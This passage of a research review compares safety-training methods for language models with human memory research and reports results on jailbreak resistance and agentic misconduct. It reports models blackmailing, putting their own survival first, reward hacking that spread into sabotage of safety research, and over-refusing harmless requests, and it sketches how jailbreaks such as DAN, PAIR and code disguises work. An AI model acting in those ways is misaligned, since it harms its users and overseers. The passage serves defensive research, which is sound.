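It is less clear that unfamiliar scenarios teach better than familiar ones, because the two datasets also differed in how Kutasov and colleagues produced the answers. For the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. The researchers describe no such rewriting for the scenarios that resembled the tests. When they left out the rewriting, misconduct after training on advice was 19%, little better than with no training.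 The rewriting therefore accounts for most of the benefit, and the familiar scenarios might have worked equally well with answers of the same quality.

On an automated assessment covering many kinds of misconduct, the model trained on advice did better overall than those trained on scenarios like the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. This is what encoding specificity predicts for narrow training, though the two models also differed in other ways.

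Encoding variability theory does not explain the drop from 15% to 3%, because it treats the item to be learned as fixed. Both sets of answers avoided misconduct in the same kind of scenario, so the cues were much the same, but the model learned to say different things in response to them. The theory could be extended to count reasons as useful cues, since a reason such as "people should decide whether to shut down an AI" applies in many situations that look nothing alike. But this extension concerns the meaning of the answer, and it would not have predicted the result from the variety of the prompts.

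The result also raises a doubt about the experiment with tools and system prompts. When a system prompt contains an argument for helping, the model may have to explain why the argument fails. Varied prompts could therefore have led the model to write better answers, and those answers, rather than the extra cues, could have caused the improvement.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried a similar approach on Gemini 3 Flash. Training on single-exchange advice conversations improved the model's behaviour on four safety tests that involved longer conversations, tools or both. But the model also picked up habits from patterns in the data. In one early version, the data included many examples of the model sensibly asking for clarification of a vague question. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

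Over-refusal can arise in the same way if training rarely includes similar situations that call for an ordinary answer. Google DeepMind researchers found that mixing in ordinary training conversations helped prevent this kind of strange behaviour.

### Teaching the reasons before the behaviour

The same training examples can also generalise differently depending on what the model learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American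 positions on political questions.

Li and colleagues call this method model spec midtraining. A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between initial training on general text and later training on example answers. The documents take many forms, but all discuss the spec's contents.

They then applied the method to misconduct by agents. The spec explained why a model should not put its own survival or goals first, and the example answers came from short conversations without tools. The table gives the average rate of misconduct on tests similar to Anthropic's.

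| Model | Before | Example answers with written reasoning, no midtraining | Midtraining and example answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Li and colleagues report that neither stage alone came close to the combined result, which is hard to fit into Atkinson and Estes's formula. In that formula, midtraining could raise g, the chance of good behaviour in the test situation before the model sees any example answers. The example answers would then add whatever carried over from chat. In Qwen2.5, the example answers cut misconduct from 68% to 48% without midtraining. If the same amount of transfer had produced the combined result of 5%, midtraining alone would have had to lower misconduct to about 7% or less, and it did not. So the midtraining documents must have changed what the model learned from the examples.

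The advantage of midtraining can disappear with enough examples. When Li and colleagues increased the number of example answers to 80,000, Qwen3 reached almost zero misconduct without midtraining, but only when the answers included written reasoning.

They also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many more detailed rules. The second and third were equally long, and both led to less misconduct than the first. The detailed rules, like varied training, cover more cases, so wider coverage does seem to help. Explanations were better than detailed rules at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, this happened 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

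OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is a reason for caution. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, and another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly. It then trained both copies on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first copy gave better answers than the second. On more realistic chat tests, the two mostly performed alike, and on agentic tests neither differed reliably from a model trained without such documents.

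The effect therefore faded as the tests became less like the training. But OpenAI deliberately left out safety training after the documents, whereas Li and colleagues found that documents worked well only when combined with example answers. OpenAI also used stories and articles about particular choices by fictional AIs rather than discussions of a spec. Kutasov and colleagues had more success combining documents about Claude's constitution with stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They also found that the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, although this later training was aimed at preventing harm.

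### Rewarding good behaviour in a single field

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, separated the effect of varied prompts from the effect of what a model learns to do with them. They wrote realistic conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering, that each called for one of 15 good traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the trait. The new model did better than a model with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate tests, with an average improvement of 9 percentage points.

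They then repeated the training on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. None of the ten tests they checked showed a significant improvement, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits. Varied situations were therefore not enough without rewarding the traits.

Broad improvement also did not require wide variety. A model trained only on the health conversations did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 14% to 40%. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that different kinds of good behaviour partly depend on shared tendencies, so strengthening honesty in medical advice can also make the model more honest about code. This resembles the "stronger connections" account of memory. But they do not report how the health-only model compared with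 the 12-field model on the same tests, so variety of fields may still have helped.

Part of the improvement came from extra refusals. On the safety tests, the model trained in all 12 fields refused 24% of the time, compared with 13% for the ordinary model. In everyday chat, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model had refused, the 12-field model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, so most of the gain cannot have come from refusals.

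The model also became less sensitive to harmful changes in its situation. When Jagadeesh and colleagues started health conversations with an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the new model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. An instruction to act as a careful adviser raised both scores by about the same amount, so the training had not simply made the model ignore its instructions.

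Bad behaviour can spread between situations too. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a November 2025 Anthropic study of models that learned to reward hack, meaning they got high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The models then began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. Chat-style safety training did not remove all of this misconduct from agentic tasks. It carried over less completely than in the health experiment, perhaps because the models had already learned to misbehave in tasks closer to the agentic tests.

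The same Anthropic study reduced the spread of misconduct with inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell the model to misbehave during training. The model then misbehaves less often when that instruction is absent. A simple explanation from encoding specificity is that the model links the bad behaviour to the instruction and loses an important cue when the instruction disappears. If so, the situation around a request can act as a strong cue, and keeping it constant can help a developer keep a behaviour from generalising.

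## Does it matter whether the model practises its own answers or copies supplied ones?

Models that practise their own answers seem to resist jailbreaks somewhat better than models that copy supplied ones. But no experiment has shown that practice makes varied prompts more useful to models, though it sometimes makes variation more useful for people. Smith and Handy found that varying the scene helped students who tried to recall each name, but not students who only saw the name again.

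Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *TELLME*, applied the human research on retrieval practice to language models. They added open-ended questions and answers to texts on finance and medicine, and models trained on the combination did better on tests of both subjects. However, another model had written the answers, and the models in training only learned to reproduce them, which is closer to restudy. As in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments with facts, on-policy training, where the model writes its own answers, is the better match for retrieval practice.

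### Consistency training

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of copying and practice in safety training. It tests consistency training, which trains a model to answer an altered prompt as it answers the plain version, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Gemma models.

They put each plain harmful request inside several jailbreaks, such as a role-play prompt or a long list of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They then fine-tuned the model to respond to each jailbroken prompt with the refusal it had given to the plain request.

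After training, the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of jailbroken requests and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. The tests included both jailbreaks from training and new ones, so these figures don't show how well refusals carried over to new types. Over-refusal also rose, with the share of harmless but jailbreak-like requests that the model answered falling from 98% to 73%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary examples would reduce over-refusal, but they did not test this.

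This method is still a form of copying. The model wrote the refusals itself, but it did so before training began, so training on them is like a student rereading their own notes. To test whether it matters who wrote the refusals, Irpan and colleagues also trained three of the models on refusals from an older model.

| Model | Attack success, own refusals | Attack success, older model's refusals | Harmless requests answered, own refusals | Harmless requests answered, older model's refusals |
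|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34% | 4% | 92% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 6% | 89% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 11% | 73% | 88% |

Training on the model's own refusals protected better than training on supplied ones in only one of the three models. In every case, the training that stopped more attacks also made the model refuse more harmless requests, so the differences may only reflect how readily each model refuses. The source of the answers can matter much more when training teaches facts. In a fact-editing experiment in *Cortex* (2026), replacing a model's own practice answers with those of Gemini 3 Pro cut the success rate from 89.5% to 21.4%.

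Irpan and colleagues also tried training the model so that its internal activity on the jailbroken prompt matched its activity on the plain one. This gave Gemini 2.5 Flash much weaker protection (52% attack success on the first set), but the model still answered 95% of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks.

Both versions depend on the model behaving well on the plain prompt. If it behaves badly there, consistency training spreads that behaviour, a danger that *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines.

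### How on-policy consistency training works

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replaced copying with practice. Their method is a form of on-policy distillation in which the student and the frozen teacher start as identical copies of the model. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student receives the jailbroken prompt and writes an answer.
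2. The teacher receives the plain request together with the student's answer. It doesn't write anything, but computes how likely it would have been to produce each token of that answer.
3. The training program compares the student's probability for each token with the teacher's.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. In the next round, the student writes new answers with the new weights.

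The comparison in the third step uses this quantity for the token y at position t:

δ_t = log P_student(y_t | jailbroken prompt, earlier tokens) − log P_teacher(y_t | plain request, earlier tokens).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student has an 80% chance of beginning its answer with "Sure" after the jailbreak, while the teacher, which is given only the plain request, has a 0.1% chance. If the student begins with "Sure", δ is log(0.8/0.001), or about 6.7, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the student instead begins with "Sorry", to which it gave a 10% chance and the teacher 90%, δ is about −2.2, and training makes "Sorry" more likely. Averaged over the student's own answers, δ gives the reverse KL divergence, a measure of the total mismatch between the two copies. It is zero only when both copies give every answer the same probability.

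The student learns to refuse because the teacher, which has no jailbreak in its prompt, assigns low probability to harmful answers. The student is never shown example refusals that it could copy.

### Results against fixed and adaptive attacks

Han and colleagues compared this method with the supervised version of consistency training on three models. They trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on another 100, each with a jailbreak based on role-play or an invented scenario.

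They then tested an adaptive attack, which is adjusted to the defence it faces. For each trained model, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model, rewarding it for prompts that obtained harmful answers. The attacker could revise each prompt up to four times after seeing the reply, and made eight separate attempts at each request. Against the models without consistency training, the attackers succeeded on an average of 97% of requests.

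| Model | Fixed jailbreaks, no training | Fixed jailbreaks, copying | Fixed jailbreaks, on-policy | Adaptive attack, copying | Adaptive attack, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 0% | 0% | about 12% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38% | 4% | 0% | about 4% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 0% | 1% | about 0% | about 0% |

Both methods stopped almost all of the fixed jailbreaks, so those attacks could not show which method was better. Under the adaptive attack, on-policy training did better on both Qwen models. On the 8B model, the difference was only about three successful attacks for copying and one for on-policy training, out of 83 requests. An appendix to the paper gives higher attack success rates for copying, 17% and 12%. On-policy training still does better with those figures, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

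On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the two methods made the model about equally resistant to jailbreaks, but copying severely damaged it. The next table shows scores on mathematics problems and on an instruction-following test.

| Model | Mathematics, before / copying / on-policy | Following instructions, before / copying / on-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 89% / 88% / 89% | 84% / 45% / 68% |
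| Qwen3 8B | 81% / 57% / 59% | 84% / 77% / 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91% / 7% / 88% | 74% / 10% / 62% |

The low attack success rate of gpt-oss-20b after copying is therefore unimpressive, because a model that fails 93% of mathematics problems is unlikely to give usable harmful instructions either. Han and colleagues also report much more over-refusal in that model. Copying itself may not have caused the collapse, since a separate experiment on the same model produced a similar one with faulty training examples that lacked the model's written reasoning.

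Qwen3 8B lost about as much mathematical ability with on-policy training as it did with copying. Its score on difficult science questions fell from 57% to 38% with on-policy training and to 17% with copying.

These experiments are closest to new-request tests, because the jailbreaks in training and in the fixed test were of the same general type. The adaptive attacker also started from examples of role-play and scenario jailbreaks. The results don't show whether practice helps refusals carry over to an unfamiliar type of jailbreak, such as a cipher.

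### How similar is this to retrieval practice?

Han and colleagues present their method as a way to keep training close to the model's own behaviour and don't compare it to human memory. But the student model does much the same as the students in the face-name experiments. It gets a prompt that makes the right answer harder to produce, attempts an answer, and receives a correction.

One advantage of practice is that it corrects the model's own mistakes. A model that copies a refusal trains only on the words of that refusal, so nothing in training has directly taught it to stop if it starts to give a harmful answer. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* with a similar on-policy method, using five kinds of attack and generating new attacks against the student in each round. They compared their model with models that other researchers had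 trained on fixed refusals.

Training a model on its own answers (on-policy training) does not reliably teach it to recover from a harmful opening. When Qwen2.5 14B was forced to begin with the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, the version trained on fixed refusals no longer refused directly, and mostly stopped or produced meaningless repetition. The on-policy version still refused in a substantial share of cases. Llama 3 8B showed the opposite result, refusing directly in 16% of cases after training on fixed refusals and 6% after on-policy training.

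The on-policy models resisted jailbreaks better overall. At least one of five attack methods succeeded on 14% of requests for Qwen and 8% for Llama, compared with 44% and 47% for the models trained on fixed refusals. But over-refusal remained severe, with the on-policy Qwen model fully answering only 31% of harmless requests, compared with 50% after training on fixed refusals and 84% before either kind of training. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also ran a closer comparison of the two methods on Llama, but they say it does not establish which is better, because the models reached different levels of resistance.

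Practice also works differently in people, who usually strengthen their memory of a name by recalling it correctly, even without feedback. In on-policy consistency training, writing a refusal does not by itself strengthen the model's tendency to refuse. If the student model already gives every token the same probability as the teacher, δ is zero and there is nothing to correct. The benefit must come from the feedback and from which answers receive it, so the Bjorks' explanation that difficult recall builds storage strength does not apply here.

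Han and colleagues' experiment also doesn't test the main finding from the face-name experiments. They had no condition with constant prompts, so they could not measure whether variety helped more with practice than with copying. Both of their methods used the same training requests and jailbreaks, so a difference in prompt variety can't explain the advantage of practice.

Variety can also help without practice. Wu and colleagues' mixture of six jailbreak methods improved resistance in a model that learned from supplied answers. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments with facts, copying varied answers worked better than on-policy training.

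### More answers or a smaller change?

The advantage of on-policy training may come more from the number of answers than from practice. In Han and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, the copying model trained on one fixed refusal for each prompt and went through the set five to nine times. The on-policy student wrote three to eight new answers to each prompt on every pass. For Qwen3 4B, that meant 144 answers per prompt, compared with five repetitions of a single refusal.

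Whether a model practises its own answers or copies supplied ones can matter a great deal. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. A model that copied one correct solution per problem generalised less well than a model that practised its own through reinforcement learning. When the copying model trained on about 138,000 solutions, as many as the practising model had written during training, it generalised about as well. They found that the larger sets of solutions contained more of the rarer methods, and that models used these methods successfully on other tasks.

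On-policy training may therefore add variety to the answers rather than the prompts. This fits the results of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, who collected 100,000 replies to plain harmful requests from each model. The Qwen model trained on fixed refusals gave the same reply more than 99% of the time, while nearly every reply from the on-policy model was different.

The number of answers is unlikely to explain everything, though. Han and colleagues also trained models to mention relevant safety facts, such as the choking risk of whole cherry tomatoes for a toddler. In that experiment, the on-policy method used no more answers per prompt than copying did, yet it did better on two of three models and equally well on the third. However, the methods also differed in learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

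Another explanation is that on-policy training changes the model less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that among the many ways to learn a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning tends to settle on those that keep the model's answers closest to the original ones. The further the answers moved, the more the model forgot. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found less forgetting with on-policy training, in tests that included jailbreak resistance. Copying answers that the model had written before training did not prevent forgetting, but having the model write new ones at the start of each pass through the training data greatly reduced it.

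Han and colleagues' models had already received safety training and refused about two thirds of the fixed jailbreaks before any consistency training. Copying could have damaged this ability while on-policy training preserved it. The jailbreak experiment also used a learning rate ten times higher for copying, which would tend to change the models more. Lowering the rate may not solve this, since Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting but left the model worse at the new task.

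A smaller change to the model explains the mathematics scores of gpt-oss-20b well, but it explains the adaptive attack results less well. The original models failed on 97% of requests under that attack, so the on-policy student must have learned something new, as well as staying close to the original, to reach near-perfect resistance. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) similarly points out that many comparisons of copying and reinforcement learning measure how well a model keeps old abilities rather than how well it generalises new ones.

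### The missing two-by-two experiment

To test whether the benefit of varied prompts depends on practice, researchers need to train models by copying and by practice, each with constant and with varied prompts. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) came close to this design with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The constant prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right, while the varied prompts replaced these names with random words and explained what each meant. The table shows a Qwen model's average success when the test used unfamiliar names for the moves, such as numbers or letters.

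| Training | Constant names | Varied names |
|---|---|---|
| Copying moves | 0% | 88% |
| Copying written reasoning and moves | 58% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67% | Not tested |

Variety made a very large difference to copying, unlike in Smith and Handy's restudy experiment. With constant names, reinforcement learning did far better than copying moves alone, but only slightly better than copying both moves and reasoning. Much of its apparent advantage could therefore come from writing out the reasoning, which the model had briefly learned to do by copying before it began practising.

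Filling the empty cell would not settle the question for this puzzle. Even with a perfect score there, variety would add 33 percentage points for practice, compared with 40 for copying with reasoning.

Testing the four conditions on refusals would need the same controls as any fair test of variety, including held-out jailbreak types and matching harmless requests. The number of different refusals the copying models train on should also match the number of answers the practising models write.

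The result that matters is the interaction, which compares the benefit of variety under the two kinds of training:

interaction = (varied practice − constant practice) − (varied copying − constant copying),

where each term is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. In Smith and Handy's second and fourth experiments, variety raised recall by 27 points with retrieval practice and lowered it by 15 with restudy, which would make the interaction 42 points, although the two groups took part in separate experiments. A clearly positive interaction for refusals would resemble this pattern. If variety helped by a similar amount in both kinds of training, that would fit the simple version of encoding variability.

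A fifth condition could show whether writing the answers matters. A second student would receive the same varied prompts, the first student's answers and the teacher's scores for them, but would never write answers itself. If it learned to refuse as well as the first student, the benefit would come from the content of the answers and the feedback rather than from practice.

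## Does varied training add cues for refusal or teach the model to ignore them?

Varied training probably adds some cues for refusal and teaches the model to ignore others, but varied harmful prompts alone don't reliably teach a model to ignore surface form. Models easily link refusal to incidental words. The most direct evidence that training can weaken those links comes from adding harmless prompts that contain the same words to the training data.

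### Two accounts of why variety helps

According to the cue account, which follows directly from encoding variability theory, each varied example links another surface form to refusal. The model would then refuse a new jailbreak that resembles one of those forms.

On the invariance account, varied training teaches a model to give the same response when an irrelevant feature of the input changes, because surface form no longer helps predict when to refuse. If a model has to refuse forgery requests in plain English, in French and in a scene from a novel, the examples have only the forgery in common, so the model comes to rely on that. The "stronger connections" account of human memory is similar.

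A small example with invented numbers shows how variety could shift a model from form to content. Suppose that the tendency to refuse is the sum of two learned weights, a for harmful content and b for the surface form of the prompt, and that each form has its own b. All the weights start at zero. Training spreads harmful requests evenly over k forms and adjusts the weights in small steps until a + b = 1 for every form. Every example adjusts a, but only one example in k adjusts the weight of any particular form. So a ends up k times as large as each b:

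a = k / (k + 1) and b = 1 / (k + 1).

With one form in training, the tendency to refuse a harmful request in an entirely new form is 0.5. With five forms, it rises to 0.83, while the tendency to refuse a harmless request in one of the trained forms falls from 0.5 to 0.17.

On the cue account, as in the sampling model, protection should weaken as jailbreaks become less like the trained forms, and over-refusal should spread as training covers more forms. On the invariance account, protection should extend even to very dissimilar jailbreaks, as long as the model can still detect the harmful content, and over-refusal should fall.

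Earlier experiments on jailbreak types don't settle the question. Wu and colleagues' mixture of six methods helped most against the methods it contained, as the cue account predicts, but also helped somewhat against jailbreaks other researchers had collected. Kim, Park and Choi's model did not learn what three endings for unfinished requests had in common, which counts against invariance. Looking inside models can help because it may show whether different jailbreaks interfere with the same signal.

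### What jailbreaks change inside a model

As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) compared the activations that 26 types of jailbreak produced in chat models. For each type, they took the activations at the end of a jailbroken request, subtracted those for the same request without the jailbreak, and averaged the differences over many requests. This average gives the direction in which that type of jailbreak shifts the model's activations.

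In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, effective jailbreaks pushed in fairly similar directions even when the prompts looked nothing alike. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.49 and 0.66. Ball and colleagues then subtracted the direction of one type while the model processed successful jailbreaks of that type and others. The average success rate across types fell from 100% to less than 5% in every model. Subtracting a random direction lowered it only to 57–71%.

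One thing the jailbreaks share is that they weaken the model's signal of harm. Ball and colleagues estimated a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful questions with harmless rewrites that kept most of the words. At the end of the prompt, effective jailbreaks had moved the activations away from this direction. When they removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak directions and repeated the subtraction, the success rate fell only to 48%, 40% and 30% in three of the models. In the fourth, MPT 7B, it still fell to 7%, so the jailbreaks must also share something else. The size of the drop in the harm signal also didn't predict how well a jailbreak worked. Jailbreaks based on poems caused one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B.

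A shared mechanism makes broad transfer possible, since a defence that protects the harm signal could work against jailbreaks that look very different. But it also limits how much invariance can help, because relying on content doesn't help much if the model can barely detect it. Suppose a jailbreak in the example above cuts the harm signal to 0.3 of its normal strength. Even after training on five forms, the refusal tendency in a new form would be only 0.83 × 0.3, or about 0.25.

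*HARC* (2026) suggests that jailbreaks differ more than these results imply. It measured harmfulness and refusal as separate signals for three attacks:

- DAN, which tells the model to play an AI without rules, lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact.
- PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, lowered the harm signal but raised the refusal signal.
- CodeAttack, which presents the request as computer code, lowered both, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones inside the model.

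With DAN and PAIR, both signals came back strongly once the model was writing its answer, but too late to change what it wrote.

Ball and colleagues could not fully separate the two signals because they took their main measurement at the end of the prompt, where models also decide whether to refuse. When they averaged over the whole prompt instead, measured harmfulness dropped less in most models.

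Because the signals differ, varied training has to teach different things for different jailbreaks. Against DAN, the model already detects the harm but needs a stronger link between detecting it and refusing, which plain harmful requests might teach. Against a request disguised as code, the model first has to detect the harm, and examples in plain English give it no practice at that. Some translated requests pose the same problem. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* found that models did not clearly separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in many languages, even though the refusal direction worked across languages.

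### Refusal training without the main signal

If many jailbreaks weaken the same signal, a developer could train the model to refuse without it. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) tried this on three chat models in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. Their "refusal feature" is the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts, so despite its name it is very close to Ball and colleagues' harmfulness direction. Four kinds of attack pushed activations against this feature. Restoring it to its usual level for harmful requests stopped most of the attacks.

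They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In a random share of cases, the training program removed the refusal feature from the model's activations, so the model had to learn to refuse without its clearest sign of harm. The program stopped removing the feature after training.

The table compares ordinary refusal training with this method on the same data. Each cell lists the figure for ordinary training first. The last column shows how often the model answered questions from XSTest, which are harmless but sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a goal in football.

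| Model | Success of automated strings | Success of PAIR | Success of human-written templates | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 28% / 13% | 29% / 12% | 7% / 6% | 96% / 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% / 17% | 43% / 22% | 15% / 7% | 88% / 88% |
| Gemma 7B | 55% / 12% | 30% / 9% | 10% / 10% | 88% / 89% |

The models became more resistant to several dissimilar jailbreaks, even though the researchers did not generate jailbreaks for the training set. The invariance account predicts this broad transfer, although varied prompts did not produce it. But the method also resembles encoding variability. With its main sign of harm missing, the model presumably learned to use weaker signs, so losing any one of them no longer prevents a refusal. These signs would be extra cues inside the model rather than in the prompt.

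The training data included 150 examples from XSTest, so the results on that benchmark are less reassuring than they look. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the method on OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Over-refusal rose from 10% to 30% on Llama 3 8B and from 6% to 17% on Qwen2.5 7B.

Some automatically generated jailbreak strings still worked against this method when they led the model to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues think this happened because they calculated the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions, and they recommend using more varied instructions.

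Chen, Wang and colleagues varied the internal disturbance instead. They argue that removing a single feature always makes the model fail in much the same way, by complying, whereas real jailbreaks make it fail in many ways. They search for a set of directions that each push the model strongly away from refusal, but in different ways. Some lead to answers in another language, and others to role-play or code. They then train the model to refuse plain harmful requests while these directions disturb it.

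The difference was clearest for CodeChameleon, a jailbreak based on code. Answers from the original Qwen2.5 7B had an average harmfulness score of 23 out of 100. Training without the refusal feature lowered this only to 19, while training with the more varied disturbances lowered it to 6. Results on Llama 3 and Mistral were similar. These results fit *HARC*'s finding that a code attack can suppress more than one signal.

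Chen, Wang and colleagues tested whether variety or number mattered by comparing a full set of 512 directions with the 64 that differed most from one another. The 64 protected Qwen equally well, so most of the 512 were redundant. This is good evidence that adding more of the same disturbance has little value, but it doesn't completely separate variety from number because the comparison had no set of 64 similar directions.

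### Why AttentionSwitch did well with plain prompts

*AttentionSwitch* gives the strongest reason to doubt that refusals need varied prompts. Its defence worked almost equally well whether it was trained on plain harmful requests alone or on three attack types. Each version used only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The model's own weights stayed fixed, and the training refusals were based on ones the model already gave.

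Fifteen examples are too few to teach a model what harm is. The five models already rejected an average of 71% of the attacks before any defence, so they could detect harm in many of them. This supports the earlier suggestion that training only had to strengthen the link between detecting harm and refusing, which plain requests can do as well as jailbreaks.

The near-tie doesn't show that variety is useless. The average hides small differences: plain prompts did slightly better than the mixture on the two least resistant models and slightly worse on the other three. Training only on human-written jailbreak templates worked best on all five models, perhaps because these templates were harder examples or more varied among themselves.

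The choice of test attacks also helped plain training. Six of the nine types add computer-generated strings to a request, which usually leaves the request easy to read. After plain training, the models did worst on PAIR and the human-written templates, which change the framing or wording, though they still rejected about 94% of each. No attack type in the test was built around ciphers, code or translation, where a model may not detect the harm. When attackers adjusted their prompts to the defence, the version with plain training rejected 85% on average.

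Varied training prompts may add little when a model already detects the harm and only needs to refuse more consistently. They are more likely to help when a prompt's wording or format keeps the model from detecting the harm.

### When refusal wording becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason the answer is right. Guard models, which label conversations as safe or unsafe, can learn such shortcuts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset for training guards. About half of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and every refusal has the label "unharmful". A guard can therefore do well on this data by treating refusal wording as proof of safety.

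To test for this, the researchers added refusal sentences, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", to the start of harmful responses. Before this change, the guard trained on WildGuardMix caught 67% of 282 harmful responses. At least one of three refusal sentences changed its verdict to harmless for 38% of the 282, more than half of those it had caught. Three control sentences, including "The capital of France is Paris", changed the verdict for less than 1%.

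The effect also grew as the refusal became more complete. "I cannot" alone changed 5% of verdicts, while the full sentence changed 21%. This fits the cue account, in which a learned link should produce more of the response when more of the familiar cue is present.

Two guards trained on a different dataset, Aegis2, or on data derived from it, were much less affected. Refusal sentences changed 5% to 6% of their verdicts, little more than the control sentences did. Aegis2 includes 5,200 extra safe responses in many styles, some of which explain the danger or offer an alternative instead of just refusing. This variety may have made refusal wording less useful as a sign of safety, as the invariance account predicts. However, the guards also differ in other ways, so the extra responses may not explain the whole difference.

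The shortcut could also distort research on refusals, because *AttentionSwitch* used WildGuard to classify whether models had rejected an attack. If a model apologised and then gave harmful instructions, WildGuard might label the answer a refusal. The effect on those results was probably small, since a person checked a sample of the answers and gave the same label as WildGuard on 96% of the harmful prompts.

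Chat models can form similar shortcuts from the wording of their own refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) took models with no previous chat training and fine-tuned them on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They kept the requests the same and changed only the answers to the harmful ones. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Answers to harmful requests in training | Harmful requests answered, on two tests | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
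|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal sentence, then an explanation | 2% and 2% | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then an explanation | 2% and 4% | 44% |
| Refusal sentence in 15 styles, then an explanation | 2% and 2% | 55% |
| Explanation only | 2% and 6% | 71% |
| Explanation that names the harmful action | 4% and 5% | 80% |

Varying the refusal sentence raised the share of harmless questions the model answered from 39% to 55%, with no loss of safety on these tests, but leaving the sentence out worked better. Even a polite phrase unrelated to refusal made over-refusal worse when it opened every explanation, so part of the problem is a fixed opening of any kind. A model can learn to produce a fixed opening whenever a request contains a risky word, whereas an explanation has to fit the request.

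Kim and Kim looked for this inside the model by finding which words in a harmless question most affected the start of the model's answer. They inspected 79 XSTest questions by hand. After training on explanations alone, the most influential words were relevant to the question's meaning in 99% of cases. After training with the stock sentence, they were relevant in only 9%, and the model usually reacted to a risky-sounding word instead.

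They also created shortcuts deliberately. In one version of the training set, only the answers to requests containing the word "drug" began with a refusal sentence. Other versions did the same for "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". Each version made the model answer fewer harmless questions containing its own word, with drops of 6 to 24 percentage points. The largest drop, for "money", is misleading, because the model also answered fewer harmless questions about money when the refusal sentence was paired with another word. They tested only 50 questions per word, so the smallest drop amounts to three questions. Still, the results for most of the words are hard to explain unless the model linked the refusal sentence to the word itself.

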